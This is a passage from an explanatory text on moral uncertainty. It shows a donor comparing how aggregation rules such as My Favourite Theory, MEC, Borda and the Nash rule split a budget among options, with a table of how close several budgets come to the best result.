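A donor who can't choose a rule can still look for verdicts that hold under different rules. Of the seven rows in the table, only Proportionality without trade gives any money to C. That budget is worse on theory 2, and no better on theory 1, than giving a third to A and the rest to B. She can therefore drop C without deciding which of the other rules is right. But those rules disagree about how to split the money between A and B, and their answers include both extremes.

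Researchers have mostly compared rules without measuring how much they agree. After seeing how often the methods in its software disagreed, Rethink Priorities concluded that uncertainty about how to handle moral uncertainty seems no less severe than uncertainty about morality itself.

One of its examples has no obvious option to reject. A village needs grazing land to feed its people, and the only land available is a forest where an endangered species of monkey lives. The decision-maker has 40% credence in a theory that favours saving the forest and 30% in each of two theories that favour razing it. Under My Favourite Theory the forest is saved, and under a plurality vote it is razed. Razing half is a possible compromise, but whether it helps depends on whether the other half can support the monkeys. Agreement between rules is most useful when a good compromise exists, as it does in the donor's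 case.

The donor should also be careful about counting how many rules favour A. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and MEC with equal ranges all give everything to A, but if she counted these as four votes for A, she could change the result by listing four versions of the marketplace. The rules are not independent either. MEC with fixed positive weights can never select an option that is worse on every theory than another available option, and Ecoffet and Lehman show that the same is true of variance voting. Both reject such options because of a shared assumption, though one few people would give up.

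Some rules violate unanimity, including the firefighting robot's rule, which changes a theory's weight from one option to the next. *Accounting for Context* proves this for a class of such rules. The proof assumes that the weights can be adjusted flexibly. It also assumes that if some theory's score for option a is higher than some theory's score for option b, whether or not they are the same theory, then some division of credence makes the rule rank a above b. Anyone who uses unanimity to reject options should therefore keep each theory's weight the same across options.

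A rough guide can still improve the donor's decision. For example, she might start with the 80:20 split and ask whether each side would prefer something else, which would lead her to B. The next table shows how close several budgets come to the best possible result under two of the rules.

| Budget | MEC with equal ranges | Nash rule, starting from the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All to A | 100% | 0% |
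| 80% to A, 20% to C | 85% | 84% |
| Half to A, half to B | 94% | 99% |
| All to B | 88% | 97% |

Dividing the money equally between A and B comes within 6% of the best result under either rule, so the donor may not need to know which rule is right. But the percentages measure different things, an average in one column and a weighted product in the other. Deciding whether a 6% loss under MEC matters more than a 1% loss under the Nash rule would require a common scale for rules, which is as hard to find as one for theories. No such scale is needed to prefer the equal division to the 80:20 split, because it scores higher on both theories (0.85 rather than 0.80 on theory 1, and 0.35 rather than 0.20 on theory 2).
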